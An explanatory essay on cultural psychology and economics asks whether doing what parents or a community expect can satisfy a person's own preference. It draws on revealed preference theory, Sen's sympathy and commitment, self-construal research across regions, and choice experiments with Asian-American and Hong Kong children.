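# Does acting on others' expectations satisfy personal preference? Evidence from across cultures

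## What is being asked when we ask whether conformity satisfies a preference?

In social psychology, conformity means bringing one's conduct into line with what other people do or expect. In everyday English, the word also suggests that the person would rather have done something else. Cultural psychologists, who compare how people in different societies think, feel and act, ask whether someone who does what a parent, an elder or a community expects has given up what she wants, or whether meeting that expectation can be what she wants. They have gathered evidence on this since the early 1990s, mostly from students and schoolchildren in North America, East Asia and India.

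A student's parents have always hoped she would become a doctor. She has offers from a medical school and a school of architecture. She accepts the place in medicine, and her parents are delighted. Did she do what she wanted?

### Four readings of one act

Perhaps she would have gone into medicine anyway. She liked biology at school, she likes hospitals, and she would have signed the same form even if her parents had had no opinion. This would be a coinciding taste, where her parents hoped for what she already wanted and their hope did not affect her choice.

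Or she may have a relational preference, meaning that she wants to be a doctor because her parents want her to be one. She chooses medicine willingly, because their wish is part of what makes it attractive to her. If they had wanted her to be an architect, she would have wanted that instead.

A student who acts from a duty she endorses might hesitate over the word "want". She believes that a daughter whose parents went without so that she could study ought to honor their hope. She has thought about the decision and stands behind it, whether or not she enjoys anatomy lectures.

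Finally, in the case of compliance, her father has told her that he will pay her fees only if she studies medicine. Without this threat, she would be designing houses.

The student signs the same form in all four cases, and most of what an outsider could observe in the following months is also the same, such as the textbooks she buys and the examinations she sits. A student may also like medicine a little, love her parents and worry about the fees, all at once. Picking one reading means claiming that one reason determined her decision, and sometimes no single reason did. If her taste and her father's threat would each have been enough, removing only one of them would not change her decision.

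### The terms

Savani, Markus and Conner, in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* (2008), observe that researchers often use "preference" and "choice" interchangeably. They define a preference as a person's inner evaluation of something as good or bad, which nobody can see directly, and a choice as the act of intentionally selecting one of several options. To measure preference separately from choice, they showed college students in Mumbai and northern California pictures of chairs, umbrellas, watches and other goods, and asked them to rate how much they liked each one from 1 ("not at all") to 4 ("a lot").

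Liking is how attractive a person rates an option, measured separately from what she chooses. The student might give architecture a 4 and medicine a 3. Choice is selecting one option among several, as when she accepts the place in medicine. Using separate terms lets us describe a student who rates architecture higher but enrolls in medicine.

An injunctive norm is a belief about what most others approve or disapprove of. The student holds one if she thinks most families in her neighborhood would look down on a daughter who refused a place at medical school. She may be wrong about the neighbors and still act on the belief. Her parents' hope is the wish of two particular people, and a student can care a great deal about that hope and very little about the neighbors' approval, or the reverse.

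Autonomy in ordinary speech often means deciding for oneself. In self-determination theory, a psychological theory of motivation, it means endorsing one's action, whether or not one chose it. A student whose father filled in her application acts autonomously in this sense if, on reflection, she is glad to go and would defend going. A student who ticks the box herself because she fears losing the fees is not acting autonomously.

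Internalization is coming to accept another person's demand, or a social rule, as one's own reason for acting. At twelve, the student revised chemistry because her mother checked her notebook. Nobody checks now that she is nineteen, but she still revises it because she thinks a future doctor ought to know it. Internalization takes time, so what began as compliance may be an endorsed duty a few years later. It also makes coinciding taste hard to establish, because a girl who grew up hearing about medicine at dinner may have acquired her fondness for biology from those conversations.

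### Why the choice alone does not settle it

*Revealed Preference and Order Representation* (Da Silva and Bonini, 2026) describes a well-known approach in economics called revealed preference, in which the analyst infers what a consumer prefers from what she picks, instead of taking her preferences as given. If she buys one bundle of goods when she could also have afforded another, she has revealed a preference for the bundle she bought.

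Economists once explained decisions by the amount of pleasure each option would bring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in the early twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, so social scientists should settle for the order in which a person ranks her options. In 1938, Paul Samuelson went further and proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not go that far. By "preference" they now usually mean a mental ranking, which a choice may or may not express.

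Some philosophers have recently given new arguments for the stricter doctrine, which Beck summarizes as the view that preferences are just patterns in what people choose. Beck argues against this revival in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* and names two common objections to the doctrine. The argument from belief is that choices depend on what people believe as well as what they want. If the student is mistaken about her father's threat, she goes to medical school because of a false belief, and an observer who ignores that belief will misjudge what she wants. The argument from causality is that people ordinarily cite a preference to explain why someone made a choice, and a pattern of choices can hardly cause the choices that make it up.

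The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, had already shown that inferring preferences from choices rules out very little. Someone who chooses x and rejects y counts as preferring x, and her "utility" is then defined as a number that is higher for x than for y. She fails to maximize it only if her choices are inconsistent, for example if she takes x today and y tomorrow from the same pair. In what Sen calls "this enchanted world of definitions", an egoist, an altruist and a political militant all appear to maximize their own utility, provided that each chooses consistently.

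Observing more choices of the same kind would not show whether the student prefers what she chooses. Suppose she always chooses what her parents would: medicine over law, law over architecture, and medicine over architecture. Her choices are consistent, and an economist could derive a complete ranking from them, but it would be her parents' ranking, whether or not she shared it.

A defender of revealed preference can reasonably reply that the options need a fuller description. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes a related point about goods, that whether someone prefers wood to bricks depends on whether she means to light a fire or build a shelter. Likewise, the student chose between medicine with pleased parents and architecture with disappointed ones. She can prefer the first option and still prefer architecture to medicine when her parents would be equally pleased with either.

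An economist would want to see what she does when her parents truly do not mind. If she still takes medicine, her own taste probably coincides with their wishes. If she switches to architecture, the other three readings all remain possible. The student who wanted what her parents wanted has lost her reason for medicine, the dutiful student may feel that her parents have released her, and the student who worried about her fees is free to switch. Choices under altered conditions are evidence, but the economist needs a theory of her reasons to know which condition to alter. Sen similarly objected that economists who rely on choice alone neglect other sources of information about what people want, and forget that a choice may be a compromise among several considerations, of which personal welfare is only one.

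Guala, a philosopher of economics, argues that preferences are dispositions to choose, rather than regularities in behavior or mental states. These dispositions depend on beliefs and can have different underlying causes in different people. On this account, an economist forecasting medical school applications can say that all four students prefer medicine without considering the causes, but someone who wants to know whether the student got what she wanted has to consider them.

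The same difficulty arises in value learning, a family of methods AI systems use to infer what people value from their choices, ratings or statements. If engineers treat each recorded choice as a sign of private taste, four students who make the same choice for four different reasons will look identical in the data.

### Sympathy and commitment

Sen also divided the reasons into sympathy and commitment. He defines sympathy as concern for others that directly affects one's own welfare, as when hearing that someone has been tortured makes you sick. It is commitment if the news leaves you feeling no worse, but you think the torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it. His first definition of commitment is choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act.

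Sen illustrates the difference with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy politely tells the second to choose, and is annoyed when he takes the large one. The second boy asks which apple the first would have taken, and he says the small one. The second replies that he has nothing to complain about, since that is the one he got. If the first boy would have taken the small apple out of sympathy, he would have lost nothing. His annoyance suggests that he would have taken it on principle, while still wanting the large one.

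Endorsed duty is close to what Sen calls commitment, while relational preference is close to sympathy but can also involve commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, separates the feeling of sympathy from action based on it. The student may feel sympathy when her parents are delighted that she has enrolled, but this does not explain why she enrolled, since a student who gave in to a threat might feel it too. On Peacock's reading, her action is based on sympathy only if the prospect of feeling better moves her, so that she would not act without it. Sen calls such action egoistic for this reason. Many daughters would not describe their motives this way. A student may want her parents to be happy for their own sake, without counting on feeling better herself, and Peacock would class her action under commitment.

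Commitment need not involve a sacrifice either. Sen's broader definition also covers a person whose choice happens to be the best one for her, though that is not why she made it. As Peacock puts it, the test is whether she would have made the same choice if she had expected another option to leave her better off. A student who would have gone to medical school regardless is acting from commitment, even if she turns out to love it. Sen admits that this can be hard to know, even about oneself.

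Guilt complicates this. Suppose the student knows she would feel terrible if she let her parents down. Sen distinguishes between acting out of a sense of duty and acting only to escape the remorse that would follow a breach of it. In the first case she has an endorsed duty, while the second is closer to compliance, except that she would impose the penalty on herself. An outsider has little chance of telling the two apart.

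Sen's two terms don't distinguish a student who chooses medicine because she loves it from one who chooses it because her father threatens her. In his scheme, both are looking after their own welfare and differ only in the consequences they face. This is a serious gap for the study of conformity, because these are the two cases most people would most want to distinguish.

Sen's remarks on the word "preference" are more useful. People use it both for what would leave someone better off and for what she chooses, and Sen accepts either use as long as nobody switches between them mid-argument. Much of the disagreement over conformity comes from this switch. The dutiful student satisfied her preference if a preference is whatever a person would choose on reflection, but she may not have if it is what she would enjoy most. If her own taste coincided with what was expected of her, she satisfied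 her preference in either sense. If she was complying, she got only what she preferred among the options her father left her.

### What "culture" means in this research

Most of these studies examine culture by comparing average responses from two countries, or from two ethnic groups in one country. Savani and colleagues define their groups more carefully than this practice suggests. By "Indians" and "North Americans" they mean people who take part in settings with particular ideas, practices and institutions. They note that everyone takes part in several such settings at once and is also shaped by class, religion, gender, language and generation. They cite earlier work in which middle-class European Americans ranked CDs more favorably after choosing them and working-class European Americans did not, a difference that a country average would not show.

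On this view, each group has its own shared model of how a good person acts. Under disjoint agency, a good action is freely chosen and expresses one's own preferences, while under conjoint agency it responds to the expectations of others and the duties of one's role. The disjoint model goes with an independent self-construal, in which people understand themselves as separate persons with their own tastes and goals. The conjoint model goes with an interdependent self-construal, in which relationships and roles are part of who they are. The dutiful student would have to explain her choice under the disjoint model, but under the conjoint model she has acted well, and a student who never considered her parents would be the one who had to explain.

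These findings don't show how any one student chooses or feels. Savani and colleagues found that students in Mumbai were, on average, less likely than those in California to choose according to their liking. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60 in 100 of the Mumbai students and 80 in 100 of the California students pick the item they like best. Most students in both groups then choose what they like, and anyone who predicted from nationality that a given Mumbai student would set her liking aside would be wrong six times in ten. Averages can also hide differences within a group. A middling score for willingness to do one's duty could come from a group in which everyone is lukewarm, or from one in which half are devoted and half are resentful.

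Much of what textbooks report about choice rests on what psychologists call WEIRD samples, meaning participants from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic societies. Researchers have usually tried to correct this by adding students from somewhere else. Those in Mumbai attended prestigious colleges, came from middle- and upper-class families, watched MTV and had money to spend, and Savani and colleagues limit their conclusions to people in similar circumstances making everyday purchases. Sen thought that commitment would seldom matter when people buy things for themselves. Choosing a shirt or a watch is therefore unlikely to involve duty, and studies of such choices may be of little use for understanding how a daughter decides on a profession.

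## Do people in different cultures understand the self differently?

Saying that the student gave up her own wishes for her parents' assumes that the two were separate. In *Culture and the Self*, Markus and Kitayama (1991) argued that psychologists had taken this separation for granted because they had mostly studied people who believed in it. They proposed that people in other cultures more often have an interdependent self-construal, meaning that they see themselves as connected to others, and that this affects how they think, what they feel and what moves them to act. They drew on anthropologists' accounts of many societies and on experiments that mostly compared Americans with Japanese, Chinese or Indian participants.

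### Two ways of understanding oneself

Markus and Kitayama thought that people everywhere have a private self, in that they know their bodies are separate from other people's and that nobody else has direct access to their dreams and passing thoughts. On their account, cultures differ in which facts about themselves people treat as important and let guide their conduct.

Someone with an independent self-construal defines herself mainly by her abilities, opinions and tastes. She sees these as stable, the same at home as at work, and thinks she ought to discover and express them. Other people matter to her mainly because she can compare herself with them and they can confirm who she is.

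Someone with an interdependent self-construal gives most weight to who she is in relation to particular people, such as her parents' daughter or her manager's junior colleague. She also has opinions and tastes, but she expects them to shift with the situation and does not think they should decide how she treats the people close to her. She tries to take her proper place and to help others reach their goals, ideally noticing those goals before anyone tells her.

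Markus and Kitayama illustrate the difference with an imagined lunch. An American host asks his friend Tom what he would like in his sandwich, and Tom picks turkey. If the host asks Tomio, who is visiting from Japan, Tomio may hesitate and say he doesn't know, because he expects a good host to have worked it out. A host who understands this remembers that Tomio mentioned liking turkey the week before and serves it without asking. Tomio gets what he likes without choosing it, so a researcher who recorded only choices would have no record of his preference.

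Markus and Kitayama also predicted that people with an interdependent self-construal would know more about others and describe them by how they act in particular settings, while people with an independent self-construal would cite lasting traits. People with an interdependent self-construal would feel less anger, because anger sets a person apart from others, and would feel best when their relationships are going well. They would also be motivated to do what strengthens their ties. Markus and Kitayama note that two people might work equally hard to get into a good college for very different reasons. For example, one might want to prove her ability, and the other might want to do right by her family.

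These predictions are about averages. Markus and Kitayama suspected that, even within the United States, the independent self-construal fits White middle-class men best and fits women and other ethnic groups less well.

### Can meeting an expectation be a source of self-esteem?

On this account, people with an independent self-construal gain self-esteem by expressing themselves and having their inner qualities confirmed, while people with an interdependent self-construal gain it by adjusting to others, restraining themselves and keeping relations harmonious. The student who sets architecture aside could therefore be proud of that choice. Markus and Kitayama stress that she is still an agent, because adjusting to others takes a good deal of self-control, which she uses to restrain desires and private feelings that might upset her relationships.

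Markus and Kitayama's best example is *sunao*, a word Japanese parents use for a quality they value in children. In the account they quote from White and LeVine (1986), a *sunao* child cooperates without giving up her autonomy, because working with others is the proper way to express and improve herself. Giving in is a sign of maturity, and bluntly asserting one's own wishes seems childish. But this describes what parents hope for, and parents have an obvious interest in believing that an obliging child has lost nothing. The passage contains no evidence from the children.

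Markus and Kitayama describe two ways in which someone might come to pursue another person's goals. Sometimes she is so absorbed in the other person's goal that she experiences it as her own, which is a relational preference. At other times her own goals remain distinct, but she can reach them only by serving someone else's, and she counts on that person to look after hers in return. Markus and Kitayama warn against romanticizing this, because people with an interdependent self-construal watch whether others are doing their part and extend such care far more to family, workmates and other members of their own group than to outsiders. Someone who serves another person's goals as part of such an exchange can be content with it without wanting the thing she agreed to do.

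Some of their material is just as consistent with reluctant compliance. They open with the Japanese proverb "the nail that stands out gets pounded down." They also cite the anthropologist Takie Lebra's claim that exclusion is the Japanese nightmare, and people who dread exclusion have a reason to meet expectations they dislike. They explain how conformity could be willing but don't estimate how often it is.

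### What the early studies did not measure

In the theory, culture shapes people's self-construals, which in turn shape their thoughts, feelings and motives. Matsumoto objected in *Culture and self* (1999) that the supporting studies had compared people from two or more countries on some outcome without measuring their self-construals.

He gives two examples. In a study of American and Indian students, the Americans judged that they were less similar to others than others were to them. The Indian students tended to judge the opposite, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the other study, American and Japanese participants gave a series of answers to the question "Who am I?" The Americans mentioned proportionally more psychological attributes when the question was general, but the Japanese mentioned proportionally more when it concerned a specific setting, such as home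 or school.

Markus and Kitayama took both results as signs of different self-construals. Matsumoto points out that this interpretation holds only if one already assumes that Americans are independent, that Indians and Japanese are interdependent, and that these self-construals produced the answers. The two countries in each study also differ in schools, languages and much else.

Matsumoto also found almost no rigorous research to justify extending the theory to Southeast Asia, South America and Africa. He found little if any support for the theory's assumptions in studies that tested them directly.

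### Problems with questionnaires and primes

Psychologists have often measured self-construal by asking people about themselves. In *Beyond the ‘East–West’ Dichotomy*, Vignoles, Owe and colleagues (2016) report that comparisons between East and West on the usual questionnaires have repeatedly failed to show the expected differences. They cite reviews that include a 2002 meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies, by Oyserman, Coon and Kemmelmeier.

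One possible reason is that people rate themselves against the people around them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a woman in Osaka consults her family before six big decisions in ten, while most women she knows consult theirs before eight. A woman in Denver consults her family before four, while most women she knows consult theirs before two. Each is asked how well the statement "I seek my family's advice" describes her. The woman in Osaka considers herself rather headstrong and gives it a low rating, while the woman in Denver considers herself close to her family and gives it a high one. Comparing the two ratings would wrongly suggest that the woman in Denver consults her family more often.

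Another problem is that some people tend to agree with whatever statement they read, and this tendency is stronger in some countries than in others. The older questionnaires had few or no reversed statements, which would, for example, balance a statement about enjoying being different with one about disliking it. Someone who agreed with most statements could therefore score high on both independence and interdependence.

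Defenders of the theory have often blamed unwelcome results on faults like these. Vignoles and colleagues accept that the faults are real, but worry that explaining away every failed prediction has made the theory impossible to refute.

Researchers can't assign people to cultures at random, so some have also tried to bring out one self-construal or the other for a few minutes, which they call priming. In one version, participants count the pronouns in a paragraph that has only singular pronouns, such as "I", or only plural ones, such as "we". Joe and Leif (2020), in *Data Replicada #2*, twice repeated a published study in which 250 online workers did this and then imagined choosing seven books for a club whose members were split between fiction and nonfiction. In the original, people primed with singular pronouns followed their own taste more closely when the club was large than when it was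 small, while those primed with plural pronouns balanced the two kinds of book whatever the club's size.

The first replication, with 1,118 participants, found a significant effect in the same direction (p = .022), but a typo had put eight books in one of the options. Joe and Leif corrected the typo and tested 1,305 more people, and the effect was far from significant (p = .43). In this second replication, people primed with "we" followed their own taste more closely than people primed with "I" who were choosing for a large club, contrary to the original researchers' prediction. The original researchers replied that the pattern went in the predicted direction in all three studies and that its size was unclear. These results concern one experiment with a complicated prediction about group size, so they cannot discredit priming in general, although counting pronouns is a weak substitute for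 growing up in Japan.

### From persons to cultures

In papers from 2009 and 2010, which Vignoles and colleagues summarize, Markus, Kitayama and their co-workers revised the theory to describe independence and interdependence as properties of the settings people live in, more than of the people themselves. A culture encourages one or the other through its practices and institutions, and individuals meet its demands in different ways. Disjoint and conjoint agency are demands of this kind. For example, if a medical school interviews applicants together with their parents, an applicant has to take her parents' views into account, however she would describe herself on a questionnaire.

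On the revised theory, different forms of interdependence need not occur together in one person. A woman might avoid standing out and yet rarely ask for help. But a society that encourages one form should also encourage the others. Kitayama and colleagues tested this in 2009 with students from four countries, using five tasks meant to measure interdependence indirectly. American students scored as the most independent and Japanese students as the most interdependent, with two European groups in between. Within each country, a student's result on one task did not predict her result on another. These findings fit the revised theory well, but four countries are too few to establish that cultures vary along a single dimension.

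### Seven dimensions instead of one

Vignoles and colleagues tested the idea on a much larger scale. First, 2,924 students, mostly at high school, in 16 countries outside North America and East Asia rated 62 statements about themselves. Seven pairs of opposites emerged from their answers. The researchers then wrote simpler statements and asked 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries how well each one described them. They encouraged people to compare the statements with one another instead of comparing themselves with their neighbors, and corrected for the tendency to agree with statements.

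The seven-way scheme fitted the adults' answers far better than the older schemes did. On a common index of fit, where 1 is perfect and .90 is the usual minimum, it scored .92. A single scale running from independent to interdependent scored .51, and a scheme with separate scales for independence and interdependence scored .52.

The adult samples came from six broad regions. The table lists each region whose average differed from the mean of all six at the 5 percent significance level, although a few of these differences did not pass the stricter test that Vignoles and colleagues also applied.

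| Area of life | Independent way | Interdependent way | Regions leaning independent | Regions leaning interdependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining oneself | Difference | Similarity | Western, Latin American | Southern and Eastern Asian, sub-Saharan African |
| Experiencing oneself | Self-containment | Connection to others | Sub-Saharan African | Middle Eastern |
| Making decisions | Self-direction | Receptiveness to influence | Western | None |
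| Looking after oneself | Self-reliance | Dependence on others | Middle Eastern, Eastern European | Sub-Saharan African, Southern and Eastern Asian |
| Moving between settings | Consistency | Variability | Latin American, Middle Eastern | Southern and Eastern Asian |
| Communicating | Self-expression | Harmony | Western, Latin American | Middle Eastern, Southern and Eastern Asian |
| Conflicting interests | Self-interest | Commitment to others | Sub-Saharan African, Latin American | Western, Eastern European, Southern and Eastern Asian |

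Cultures did not vary along a single line from less to more independent. Groups that scored as more independent on one dimension often scored as less independent on another. Correlations between dimensions ranged from −.89 to .88, and almost half were negative. The strongest negative correlation was between self-containment and self-reliance. Groups whose members kept their feelings more separate from their families' tended to rely more on others for help.

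Latin American samples were at least as independent as Western ones on six of the seven dimensions, although Markus and Kitayama had classed Latin Americans as interdependent. People in the Middle Eastern samples were self-reliant and strongly connected to their families. Western samples, supposedly the most self-centered, placed the most weight on commitment to others. Self-interest was highest in the poorest countries, and Vignoles and colleagues suggest that people there may be adapting to hard conditions.

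The researchers discarded nine other samples after finding duplicated cases in the data. They recruited the remaining 55 through acquaintances, workplaces, community groups and public places, and none is representative of its country. But the regional patterns are probably more than noise, because a statistical procedure placed 43 of the 55 samples in the correct region using only each group's seven scores.

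### Who decides without the family?

Self-direction versus receptiveness to influence is the dimension most relevant to the student's case. Only Western samples scored above average on self-direction, by about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Southern and Eastern Asian samples were almost exactly average, and Latin American, African and Middle Eastern samples were slightly but not reliably below average. Region accounted for 23 percent of the variation between cultural groups on this dimension, compared with 93 percent on self-containment, so region alone is a poor predictor of how a group's members make decisions.

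Of the 55 groups, adults in mainland Japan scored highest on self-direction, and adults in Hokkaido, in northern Japan, came third. Adults in Colorado tied for twelfth. The two Chinese samples ranked 40th and 41st, just above Iceland at 42nd. In Peru, city dwellers ranked fifth and villagers ranked last.

Adults in the Japanese samples did not describe themselves as letting their families steer their decisions, which is the opposite of what a reader would expect if they took Japan as the model of an interdependent culture. They did look interdependent in other respects. The samples ranked near the bottom for self-reliance and in the last two places for consistency, meaning that these adults described themselves as depending on others and changing with the setting.

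I would not put much weight on Japan's exact rank. The mainland sample had 211 people and the Hokkaido sample had 73, whom the researchers recruited at public lectures on psychology. More importantly, the final questionnaire measures self-direction with two statements, "You prefer to do what you want without letting your family influence you" and, scored in reverse, "You always ask your family for advice before making a decision." Someone who never consults her family may still defer to her employer. In the earlier study, students also rated a statement about giving up an activity they enjoyed if their family disapproved, which is closer to the question here, but the adult questionnaire had no equivalent.

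We also can't use these two statements to distinguish the four readings of the student's decision. She may always ask her parents' advice because she endorses a duty to do so, or because she wants them to keep paying her fees. If she has a relational preference, she may not know how to answer the first statement, since her parents' wishes are part of what she wants.

### How much of the two-way contrast survives

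The evidence does support a weaker version of the contrast. Vignoles and colleagues also scored their samples for individualism, using published country scores and the participants' own values and beliefs. People in more individualist samples saw themselves as more different from others, more self-contained, more self-directed and more outspoken. Self-direction had the strongest correlation with individualism of the seven dimensions, at .75. Asian samples stressed similarity, harmony and adapting to the setting, much as Markus and Kitayama had said of Japan.

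Non-Western cultures do not share one model of the self, and Japan is not a standard case for them. Vignoles and colleagues go further, concluding that it is not useful to call any culture independent or interdependent in general. Their evidence supports this for self-descriptions. But the revised theory also covers practices and institutions, which they did not measure, and cultures might still differ along a single scale from independent to interdependent in those areas.

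This research leaves the claim about self-esteem largely untested. None of the 22 statements in the final questionnaire is about how people feel after doing what their family wanted, and a person who calls herself receptive to influence could be proud of it or resigned to it. Researchers can get closer to an answer by giving people a task someone else chose for them and seeing how willingly they work at it.

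## Do Asian-American children do better on tasks their mothers chose?

In an experiment published in 1999 by the psychologists Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper, Asian-American children did best on word puzzles when they believed their mothers had picked them, while European American children did best when they picked for themselves. When other psychologists gave schoolchildren in Hong Kong a similar task, the children found more words if they had chosen the task themselves than if they thought their mothers had. But children who felt close to their mothers said they liked the task about as much either way.

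The 1999 result went against a common American assumption. Patall, Cooper and Robinson (2008) note in their meta-analysis of research on choice that most Americans believe having choices promotes health and happiness. Psychologists also had plenty of evidence to support this view. In *What Drives Whom?*, Hernandez and Iyengar (2001) cite studies of young children, college students and elderly people in institutions that link choice to greater intrinsic motivation (the wish to do an activity for its own sake) and other benefits. Choice seemed to help even when it was trivial or illusory.

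### Anagrams from a child, a stranger or a mother

Iyengar and Lepper ran their first study in San Francisco's Japantown with Asian-American and European American children aged seven to nine. Iyengar describes the procedure in her TED talk *The art of choosing*. An experimenter called Miss Smith showed one group six piles of anagrams and let each child pick a pile and a marker pen. She told a second group which pile and pen to use. She told a third group that their mothers had chosen both.

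The mothers had not actually chosen the puzzles or pens. Each child in the second and third groups got the same ones that a child in the first group had picked, so all three groups worked on the same material.

European American children solved about two and a half times as many anagrams when they chose the pile themselves as when Miss Smith or their mothers supposedly chose it. It made no difference which of the two had supposedly chosen. Some children were visibly embarrassed that anyone had consulted their mothers, and a girl named Mary said, "You asked my mother?"

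The Asian-American children performed best with the pile they thought their mothers had chosen, second best with the one they chose themselves, and worst with Miss Smith's choice. As Miss Smith was leaving the room, a girl named Natsumi tugged on her skirt and asked her to tell Natsumi's mother that Natsumi had done it just as she was told.

The Asian-American children did better when they picked a pile themselves than when a stranger picked it, so choosing did matter to them. Hernandez and Iyengar report that performance on this comparison did not vary by culture, although the European American children were significantly more committed to the activities they had chosen than the Asian-American children. The large difference between the two groups appeared when the children thought their mothers had chosen.

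Matching the puzzles this way made the groups' tasks equally hard, but not equally appealing. Every child in the first group got her favorite pile, while each child in the other groups got some other child's favorite. If favorites were spread evenly over the six piles, only one in six children in those groups would have received her own favorite. Some of the European American children's poor performance may therefore have come from working on a less appealing topic, rather than from having no say. The Asian-American children in the third group had the same disadvantage and still outperformed those who got their favorites, which makes their result more impressive.

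Iyengar calls these Asian-American children first-generation and says that their immigrant parents' approach to choice strongly influenced them. The study tested immigrants' children in one American city, and children in Tokyo or Seoul might respond differently. Matsumoto's objection to the early research on self-construal also applies, because the researchers inferred how the children understood themselves from their ethnic background.

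### Game pieces from classmates or from a rival school

In the second study, Asian-American and European American fifth graders played a computer game that taught math. Some of them made about half a dozen choices that did not affect the math, such as which icon to use as a game piece. The others played with the same icons, but half of them believed that their classmates had chosen the icons, and half believed that third graders at a rival school had.

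The European American children were more committed and learned more when they made these choices themselves. As with the anagrams, they did not care much who had chosen for them. The Asian-American children were most motivated and learned most when their classmates had chosen, less when they had chosen for themselves, and least when the third graders had chosen. The researchers also looked at whether the children preferred harder problems, how engaged they were and how much they said they liked mathematics.

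The math game makes some explanations of the anagram result less likely. A child might reasonably think she will be good at a pile her mother picked, because her mother knows her, but classmates who pick a game piece give her no information about which problems she can solve. Obedience to elders also cannot fully explain the result, because classmates do not ordinarily have authority over a child as mothers do.

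But unlike the classmates, the third graders were strangers, were younger, and went to a rival school. An Asian-American child who worked less hard with their icons may have felt no connection to them, or she may have disliked taking instructions from younger children. Hernandez and Iyengar describe the third graders as both unfamiliar and lower in status, and the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two.

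### The explanation from collective agency

Hernandez and Iyengar explain the results of both studies by a difference in who people think should initiate action. They argue that people with personal agency are most motivated by acts they initiate themselves, while people with collective agency are most motivated by acts that originate in a group they belong to. These concepts are similar to disjoint and conjoint agency. On this account, a European American child feels a loss when anyone else chooses for her, even her mother, while an Asian-American child feels it only when an outsider chooses.

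Hernandez and Iyengar's explanation covers more than one motive. In some passages, the Asian-American child wants to fit in with people she is close to. In others, she sees her mother's choice as a chance to meet her obligations. They also adopt Markus and Kitayama's idea of self-restraint, but a child who restrains a desire still has it, so restraining herself is different from coming to want what her mother wants.

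In her talk, Iyengar also suggests that success for these children was as much about pleasing important people as about satisfying their own preferences, and adds that one could say other people's preferences had shaped the children's own. The experiment fits both descriptions. In the first, a child's own taste is separate from her wish to please her mother, and she may have to sacrifice one for the other. In the second, she has no such conflict because her mother's choice has changed what she wants.

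Hernandez and Iyengar acknowledge a bias in their theory and in the research behind it. Researchers had assumed that personal agency would be absent in interdependent cultures and that collective agency would do only harm in independent ones. At the time, nobody had studied situations in which a group's choice might motivate European Americans, although it presumably often motivates Americans who join a campaign or a design team.

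They also suggest that one person may be able to switch between the two kinds of agency. In an experiment they describe, people familiar with both Chinese and American culture looked at images from one or the other, such as a Chinese dragon or the American flag. Those who saw Chinese images were more likely to explain an event by the character of a group, and those who saw American images by the character of an individual. Asian-American children grow up with both cultures, so hearing about their mothers may have brought one set of expectations to mind. But the experiment tested how people explain events, so it is weak evidence about how hard a child will work.

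### Does closeness to the mother explain it?

Bao and Lam, psychologists at the University of Hong Kong, thought that Iyengar and Lepper had confused choice with autonomy, two things that self-determination theory distinguishes. In *Who Makes the Choice?* (2008), Bao and Lam proposed that children can act autonomously on someone else's choice when they feel close to the person who made it. Closeness helps them internalize the choice, so it motivates them as their own would, but they feel forced if the relationship is cold.

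Bao and Lam's first study used real decisions. They asked 56 children in grades four to six at two Hong Kong schools about their after-school courses. Thirty-three children said they had picked the course themselves, and 23 said their mothers had. The children rated how willing they were to attend, how interesting the course was and how much they liked it, and Bao and Lam averaged these ratings into a motivation score from 1 to 6. They measured the children's closeness to their mothers with a questionnaire that included statements such as "my mother says nice things about me" and, scored in reverse, "my mother does not really love me."

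Children who had chosen their own course were more motivated on average than those who had not (5.09 versus 4.51). This difference came mainly from children who did not feel close to their mothers. Among children who did feel close, who chose the course made no reliable difference.

Bao and Lam saw that mothers and children having the same preferences could explain this. A mother who is close to her son may know that he loves karate and sign him up for it, when he would have picked it anyway. The mix of boys and girls also differed between the two groups. For both reasons, Bao and Lam ran an experiment.

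In the second study, 58 fifth graders looked for words hidden in a grid of 72 Chinese characters. Each child worked for ten minutes on one of three puzzles, about people, animals or places. The children in one class chose their own puzzles. The researchers told the other class that they had telephoned the children's mothers, who had chosen for them. They had actually assigned the puzzles to match the first class's choices. The third study repeated this with 48 fifth graders, using their homeroom teachers in place of their mothers.

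The last three columns of the table give the effect of choosing for oneself on reported motivation, for children whose closeness score was one standard deviation below average, average, or one standard deviation above. Zero means it made no difference who chose. Only the figures of .33 and above are statistically significant.

| Who chose, if not the child | Motivation: own choice / other's choice | Words found: own choice / other's choice | Effect when less close | Effect at average closeness | Effect when closer |
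|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother (after-school course) | 5.09 / 4.51 | No puzzle | .45 | .18 | −.09 |
| Mother (puzzle, as the child was told) | 5.00 / 4.32 | 16.11 / 13.52 | .59 | .33 | .07 |
| Teacher (puzzle, as the child was told) | 4.96 / 4.00 | 16.71 / 12.83 | .61 | .35 | .10 |

In the second study, these effects amount to a gap of roughly 1.4 points on the six-point scale for children less close to their mothers, 0.8 for the average child and 0.2 for closer children. Even the average child, who felt fairly close to her mother, was noticeably less keen on a puzzle she thought her mother had picked.

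The children's motivation also varied more when they thought someone else had chosen the task. When they chose for themselves, their scores clustered near 5, with a standard deviation of 0.76 in both experiments. The standard deviation was 1.44 when they thought their mothers had chosen and 2.03 when they thought their teachers had. Scores for the teachers' choices averaged 4.00 on a scale from 1 to 6, and with that average the standard deviation can't be much above 2.4. The children must therefore have been sharply divided, with some delighted by the task, others hating it, and very few scoring near the average.

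### The gap that closeness did not close

Closeness affected what the children said about the puzzles, but Bao and Lam detected no effect on how well the children did them. In the second study, the gap of about 2.6 words between the two classes was not reliably smaller among children who felt close to their mothers. If anything, the estimated gap was slightly larger. The third study showed the same pattern, with a gap of nearly four words that did not depend on closeness to the teacher.

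This is odd if closeness works by giving children real enthusiasm for the task. In both experiments, more motivated children tended to find more words, so children who adopted their mothers' choices as their own should have found more too. However, the samples were small and could have been insufficient to detect a modest improvement.

The questions may partly explain this. Bao and Lam asked the children how much they liked the anagram "chosen by you (or your mother)", so a child in the second group had to say whether she liked her mother's choice. A child who loves her mother may not want to say no. Some of the high ratings could therefore reflect loyalty, which wouldn't help a child find words in a grid. Children who felt close to their mothers also gave high ratings whoever had chosen, and because the scale stopped at 6, those ratings couldn't differ much.

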